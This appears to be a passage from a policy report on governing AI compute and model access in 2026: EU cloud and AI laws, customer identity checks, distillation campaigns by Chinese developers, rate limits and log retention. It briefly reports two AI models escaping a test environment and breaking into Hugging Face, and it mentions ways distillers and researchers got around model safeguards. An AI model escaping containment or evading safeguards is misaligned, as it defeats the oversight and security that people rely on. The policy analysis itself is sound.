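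When the Commission proposed the law in 2022, cloud companies objected mainly to the idea of equivalence, arguing that a provider cannot guarantee how well a customer's software will run on a competitor's machines. The final text partly addresses this objection by requiring only reasonable measures and not making the old provider rebuild the service on the new one's infrastructure. In November 2025, the Commission proposed relaxing the switching rules for customised services under older contracts, but not for bare infrastructure. That change would give providers another reason to argue that their product is more than infrastructure.

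The switching rules might also affect who ends up with a fine-tuned model. Customers can take away data they helped generate by using a service, unless the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets protect it. A customer that supplied every training example could claim that the resulting LoRA weights are partly its own work. The provider would probably reply that the weights reveal how its closed model is built. If customers won that argument, a competition law would have weakened the provider's control over the weights, and that control is a main reason for leaving hosted fine-tuning out of infrastructure rules. The customer of a closed model would still gain little, because LoRA weights are almost useless without the model they modify.

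### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June, aims to reduce Europe's dependence on the three non-European companies that control over 70% of its cloud market, and to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Its purpose is not to regulate AI training in the cloud. The proposal was still going through the legislative process when the European Parliamentary Research Service updated its briefing on 18 November 2026.

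The proposal takes its definition of a cloud computing service from NIS2 and does not define IaaS, PaaS or SaaS. It defines "frontier AI" as models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and "approach, reach or exceed the current state of the art". The definition has no FLOP threshold. The term helps to decide which projects receive public computing time, which also requires at least three member states to take part and pool resources.

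Article 1 of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act lists five main kinds of measure: research initiatives, faster construction of data centres, a "sovereign" cloud and AI offer, less dependence on foreign technology, and wider use of the cloud by public bodies. The list does not include identifying customers who train large models. The part of the proposal that affects cloud companies most directly sets four levels of assurance for services sold to the public sector. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report written with Zuzanna Warso, Irion (2026) expects this part to preserve the status quo.

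### Training that the Commission may never hear about

The EU's AI Act regulates models, so a developer cannot escape it by moving from bare servers to a managed platform. This avoids much of the trouble that the US has had with service categories. The Act also applies to Google when it trains on its own chips and to American developers that rent from American companies. The 2024 US proposal would have required no training report in either case.

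The July 2026 amendments left this approach intact. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent website about the Act, concludes that the amendments did not roll back any rules already in force, including the duties on model providers. The amendments also made the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, solely responsible for AI systems, such as chatbots, whose developer also made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

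Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, evaluate their models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

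These powers apply only to models placed on the EU market. A company that trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and offers it only in the United States has no provider duties, even if it rents the chips in a data centre outside Paris. A company can also fall outside these duties if it keeps a model for internal use. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that only helps its developer's researchers design the next one might meet neither condition, even though someone could steal its weights or it could cause harm during testing.

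Even for models the AI Act covers, the Commission depends heavily on what developers tell it. It can designate a model as a systemic risk and fine a provider that failed to notify it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can also evaluate models before release, though it can use these powers only on models it knows about. Cloud companies have billing records that could reveal an undeclared training run, but the Act does not require them to check those records or report what they find.

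The EU can be late to learn of incidents involving AI models. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission has since opened complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on AI models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. A whistleblower may know far more about a training run than a cloud provider does, but has to decide to come forward.

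## Governing access to ready-made models

Customers can use a ready-made model's answers to commit crimes, automate deception on a scale that no human staff could manage, or train a rival model, although they can't train models on the provider's machines. The company that runs the model can limit these uses by choosing its customers, restricting what each may ask for, and keeping records of what they do. Most of these controls are company policy, and governments have only begun to consider which should be required by law.

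### Harm from answers alone

Individual requests can look ordinary even when they are part of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.4 million messages, in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of a normal role-playing service, and nothing in any single exchange revealed the fraud. Even if every message had taken a second of an H100's time, the operation would have kept only two chips busy, too few to trigger any rule based on amounts of computing power.

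Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing this to a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That was in February. By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers, and gave totals for five of them:

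| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Even Alibaba's campaign was small by the standards of compute rules. If each exchange was a 500-word answer from a trillion-weight model, about 48 H100s at 40% utilisation could have produced them all in the three months. Exchanges ten times as long would have needed about 475 chips, fewer than the 758 at which the November 2026 export rule begins to apply. Training a trillion-weight student model on the 75 billion words in the 500-word answers would also take little compute, about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or less than half a percent of 10²⁶. A developer can therefore gain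 a good deal from distillation without coming near any of the usual thresholds.

The student model does not inherit the teacher's safeguards, which is Anthropic's main safety argument against distillation. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations in September, calling distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Some of the evidence comes from other sources, however. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, in a story carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Google reported a single campaign that sent over 100,000 requests to its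 Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

### Identity and ownership checks

OpenAI checks API customers in stages. A new developer needs only a phone number to create a first API key, the password that lets a program use the service, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*. Some models and features require more. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets out two procedures, and a customer may have to complete either or both:

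- A business gives its legal name, address, tax or registration number and intended use, with official documents. OpenAI may compare these with public registers and screen the business for risk.
- A person photographs an original government identity document and may have to take a matching selfie. Scans and digital identity cards don't count.

Each person can verify only one account or organisation, so a proxy service that wants 5,000 verified accounts needs 5,000 people willing to let it use their faces, or convincing forgeries. When OpenAI was preparing the scheme in 2025, Singh reported in *Business Standard* that one document could verify an organisation every 90 days, so OpenAI has since tightened the limit. OpenAI's published requirements do not mention a business's owners, whom Egan and Heim's scheme for compute providers would have identified.

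Anthropic can require customers to prove their identity after its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail this check.

Anthropic also restricts customers by ownership. Since September 2025, it has refused service to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the organisation itself operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* explains that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary in another country may be unable to refuse. The rule covers some customers that the November export rule seems to miss. If three Chinese companies each owned 20% of a start-up in Singapore, the start-up would have no Chinese parent and so would probably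 not be a D:5 company, but Anthropic would still refuse to serve it.

An ownership rule works only if the seller can find out who the owners are. According to Anthropic, MiniMax ran a proxy service offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. Some customers also had users of their own who did not know they were using Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as their own models' work. Even a perfect check on the account holder would not have revealed that one of these users was an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company.

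### Tiered access and the June 2026 order

A developer can also divide its models by how dangerous they are. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models that the company considers a large enough step up in capability to need extra precautions. Only approved partners can use the three called Mythos, while the three called Fable are on general sale with stronger safeguards, for example against requests for help with hacking.

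Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which is what one would expect if few outsiders can get an account. Researchers at Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity but gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. One company's restrictions protect its own model but push some of the problem onto less strict competitors, which is an argument for a common minimum standard.

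Fable has not been entirely inaccessible. In July 2026, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling it to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

The US government briefly imposed its own limits on both model families. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic said it could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it switched off the models for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the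 licence requirement for Mythos 5. It ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*), after Anthropic had added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

Better customer records might have prevented some of that disruption, because Anthropic could have kept serving people it knew to be American. But even a thorough check on every organisation would not have been enough, because the order applied to people, and a verified American company may have employees of many nationalities. One customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

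The order also relied on a new legal theory. It treated answering requests through an API as releasing controlled technology, contrary to BIS's older opinions on the remote use of software. Mayer Brown also suggests a narrower reading, in which the government was responding to the hacking abilities of two particular models, not claiming power over AI services in general. The order lasted 18 days, so no court had to choose between these readings while it was in force.

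### Limits, monitoring and bans

Rate limits cap the number of requests, or the amount of text, that an account can send in a minute or a day. They make abuse visible, since an attacker has to open more accounts. They are weak against distillation. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account, one every 100 seconds. A programmer with a busy coding agent can easily send more than that.

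Providers therefore look at content and patterns as well as volume. A classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise particular kinds of text, can check each request and answer and block the worst immediately. Other software compares accounts. A single request for careful data analysis raises no suspicion, but tens of thousands of near-copies from hundreds of accounts, all on the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is assembling training data. In the February cases, Anthropic noticed identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and traced some accounts to named researchers.

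The provider can also make its answers less useful to a distiller. The most valuable material is the model's reasoning, the steps it works through before answering, so Anthropic shows customers a summary and encrypts the original. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further safeguard, added since August 2026. In a long conversation, the customer's software sends the encrypted reasoning back with each new request. The API now checks that nobody has altered the earlier part of the conversation, because distillers had used such alterations to expose the reasoning. The check applied at first only to new accounts, where Anthropic saw the most abuse, and now covers all API accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It also affects honest developers, because many programs shorten old conversations to save money and some of those now need rewriting.

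Connecting requests across weeks and accounts requires someone to keep them. Anthropic keeps the prompts and answers of its six restricted models for at least 30 days. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each exchange and then discarding it cannot detect sophisticated misuse, which may consist of many harmless-looking tasks in different sessions. The same records can expose stolen keys. In one case in the September report, for about three weeks, a hacker used an API key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations. An identity check would not have helped, because the key belonged to a legitimate customer.

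When a provider is sure enough of misuse, it closes the account, but banning accounts one at a time works badly. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, notes that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours in the February campaigns. When Anthropic later banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network first, so that it can ban the whole network at once.

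Some companies then publish what they found. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams that used ChatGPT to write messages, and Anthropic has published similar collections since March 2025. These reports warn other companies and give the public a rare view of misuse. But the companies choose the cases, and Anthropic says its examples are notable rather than typical, so readers can't calculate from them how common misuse is or what share goes unnoticed.

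### Models sold through another company's cloud

Many businesses buy access to Claude or OpenAI's models through a cloud company they already use. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the models and bills the customer. The model's developer has no direct relationship with the customer. The two companies have to agree on who monitors for misuse, and their arrangement changed twice in 2026.

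AWS ran automatic classifiers, did not store prompts or answers, and shared at most anonymous statistics with the model's developer, according to an April copy of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. This was a selling point because hospitals and banks could use a model without adding its developer to the list of companies that handled their data.

Fable 5 became an exception to this in June. To use it on Bedrock, a customer had to let AWS send its prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and might have staff review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported complaints about the requirement. A healthcare developer had a legal agreement covering patient data with AWS but none with Anthropic. A German practitioner called the change a deal breaker, and others worried that US authorities could demand the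 records. The arrangement lasted three days before the export order took Fable 5 off the market.

By November the logs had moved back to Amazon. The table draws on AWS's *Data retention*, a later version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and Anthropic's policy for direct customers.

| Service | Who keeps prompts and answers | Who may review them |
|---|---|---|
| Fable, direct from Anthropic | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Anthropic, by automated review at first |
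| Fable on Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS, including staff if a classifier flags them |
| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS, flagged traffic only, for up to 30 days | AWS, by automated review |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nobody | Nobody, after the answer |

Eligible customers can avoid some of this retention. For other customers, the company that owns the machines now monitors a service that NIST would classify as software. If a law made the model's developer alone responsible for investigating misuse, the duty for Bedrock customers would fall on a company that does not have the records.

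Divided records also make distillation harder to detect. Anthropic found proxy networks that spread their requests across its own API and other companies' clouds, so each seller saw only a fraction of the network. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic shares technical indicators with cloud companies and other developers, and the encrypted-reasoning check applies to its models on every cloud, but neither measure lets one investigator see the whole pattern.

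A third arrangement lets the customer keep the logs. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, a business can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of them and sends any warnings to the customer's security team, without requiring any Anthropic employee to look at them. OpenAI announced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. Such an arrangement suits a bank worried about a stolen key or a rogue employee. It would be a poor safeguard against a customer that was itself the wrongdoer, since that customer would receive the warnings. Anthropic limits this danger by choosing which organisations are eligible, and its real-time classifiers still apply to them.

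### Proposals to make the controls law

No US rule in force requires providers to identify their customers, even those who rent servers, so a rule for APIs would have no existing duty to build on. Changing one definition would extend the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to customers who buy model outputs, but the proposal would then cover every chatbot user abroad. A narrower duty would apply only to high-risk use, which drafters would have to define by access to certain models, very large volumes, or resale to others. The main proposals of 2026 concern distillation instead.

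The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in April 2026, has advanced the furthest. It aims to stop foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features of closed-source, American-owned" models (U.S. Congress, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill would have the government assess extraction campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and sanction them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). It therefore targets distillers and does not change the checks sellers run on their customers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by IAPS, a think tank that wants the government to go further. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

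The bill's hardest problem is how to define model theft. The committee's definition relies heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, and the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) considers it too broad. A company writes its own terms and can change them, so a private contract would help decide whom the government sanctions. A test based on fraud, such as the use of false identities and stolen cards, would cover the campaigns in Anthropic's reports without threatening a researcher who trains a small model on a few thousand answers.

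American developers are also in an awkward position when they claim ownership of their models' answers, because publishers and artists are suing several of them for training on copyrighted work without permission. Fortune (2026) described the argument over Anthropic's February accusations as one about where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

A second House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026, would leave NIST to define distillation attacks. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, explains that NIST would have to distinguish attacks from the ordinary sharing that helps open models develop, and then write voluntary standards for preventing attacks. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had already recommended that providers detect distillation campaigns more thoroughly, change their models'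 answers when they suspect one, and share what they learn.

The executive branch has mostly issued warnings. A White House memorandum in April 2026 accused foreign entities of distilling American models, but by mid-October the government had not put the accused developers on the Entity List or adopted a comprehensive policy on distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

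Europe has gone further on misuse reporting, requiring providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents. That duty would probably not supply the figures missing from the companies' own reports, because most fraud and distillation is not serious enough to count. A reporting law could require providers to state how many accounts they banned, how many identity checks they demanded, how many of those checks were failed, and how many campaigns they attributed to an organisation. Providers already have these numbers, and publishing them would reveal little about any customer.

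Company controls already seem to have slowed some developers. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of the GLM-5.5 model partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one person's account of one delay, but the source is on the side that has no reason to praise the safeguards.

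### The case against

Identity checks and stored logs create collections of sensitive data that someone could steal, sell or subpoena. When OpenAI introduced its checks in 2025, a developer complained in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement* about handing over biometric data that might be auctioned if the verification company went bankrupt. Providers can reply that they delete logs after a month and that customers can now hold their own, but holding their own logs is mainly an option for large organisations. Anthropic designed its scheme with more than 100 corporate customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. A two-person company with patient data has less bargaining power and may have to stay on an older model.

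Checks also cost proportionally more for small customers. BIS estimated that verifying one infrastructure customer costs $39. That is trivial for a company that spends $10,000 a month on a model's answers, but it is almost eight times the sale to a student who wants to spend $5. The seller would either absorb the loss or turn the student away. Automated document checks may be much cheaper, but they make errors that nobody corrects.

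OpenAI says that staff cannot override a verification result or give further details of a decision. In another forum thread, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a long-standing customer describes passing the document check but still being refused, with no reason given and no second attempt allowed. People without a passport or a card from a supported country cannot start the process. OpenAI does let refused customers keep the access they already had. A legal duty would also need to include at least a reason and an appeal, because a customer refused under a law could expect every other seller to refuse it too.

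The objection that most affects safety is that someone who fails a check can download an open-weight model and run it on rented machines, where no model company reads the requests. One of the largest models, with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it would need at least 18 H100s, at roughly $36 an hour. That price would matter to a student but hardly to a criminal group, and smaller models run on a single chip. Eighteen chips are far below the threshold of the November export rule, though the 2024 proposal would have required an identity check on a foreign customer renting them.

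The checks are still useful despite displacement, because the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. In that time, a software company can use the newest closed model to find and fix flaws in its products before attackers have an equally capable model. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because nobody can fix human biological vulnerabilities in four months. The gap also depends partly on distillation. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all publish the weights of some of their models, so a distillation campaign against a closed model can produce a model that anyone can download for free, without the original's safeguards.

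### Where an identity duty could begin

The simplest rule would require an identity check on every account, as the 2024 infrastructure proposal did. At BIS's rate of $39 per account, a service with 10 million API accounts would spend $390 million, mostly on checking people who pose no risk. Someone determined to distill a model would use false documents or stolen keys.

A volume threshold would spare small customers, as it does in Egan and Heim's scheme for training. But answers are much easier to divide among accounts than a large training run is among providers. Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation of how busy each account was:

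| Campaign | Accounts | Average exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi over 20 days | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Requests forwarded by Moonshot over ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

On these averages, a threshold of 1,000 exchanges a day per account would have missed all three campaigns, and a threshold of five would cover nearly everyone who uses the service for work. A volume threshold would have to apply to all of a customer's accounts combined, but the provider can add them up only after discovering that they belong together. Such a threshold is still useful for openly large buyers, especially resellers and companies that reserve capacity. These buyers are few and already sign contracts, and resellers could be required to check their own customers.

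A capability threshold suits dangerous skills better. If only certain models can give real help with an attack, the seller can fully check every customer who wants those models and leave the rest alone. Mythos, for example, is already limited to a small group of approved partners. Deciding which models qualify is difficult, because a fixed list soon goes out of date and developers have an interest in keeping their products off it. Such a threshold also does little against distillation, because Alibaba's campaign targeted the general reasoning of models that anyone could buy.

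For ordinary accounts on ordinary models, checking customers' identities only when their activity looks suspicious is cheaper than checking everyone at sign-up. If 10,000 of the 10 million accounts were fraudulent, and monitoring flagged 90% of those and 0.1% of the honest ones, the provider would demand identification from about 19,000 customers, at a cost of around $740,000. Slightly more than half of those customers would be honest and would need a quick way to clear themselves. The provider would also need enough stored history to notice suspicious patterns, so a law that required these checks but allowed every customer to refuse data retention would leave it with little evidence to act on.
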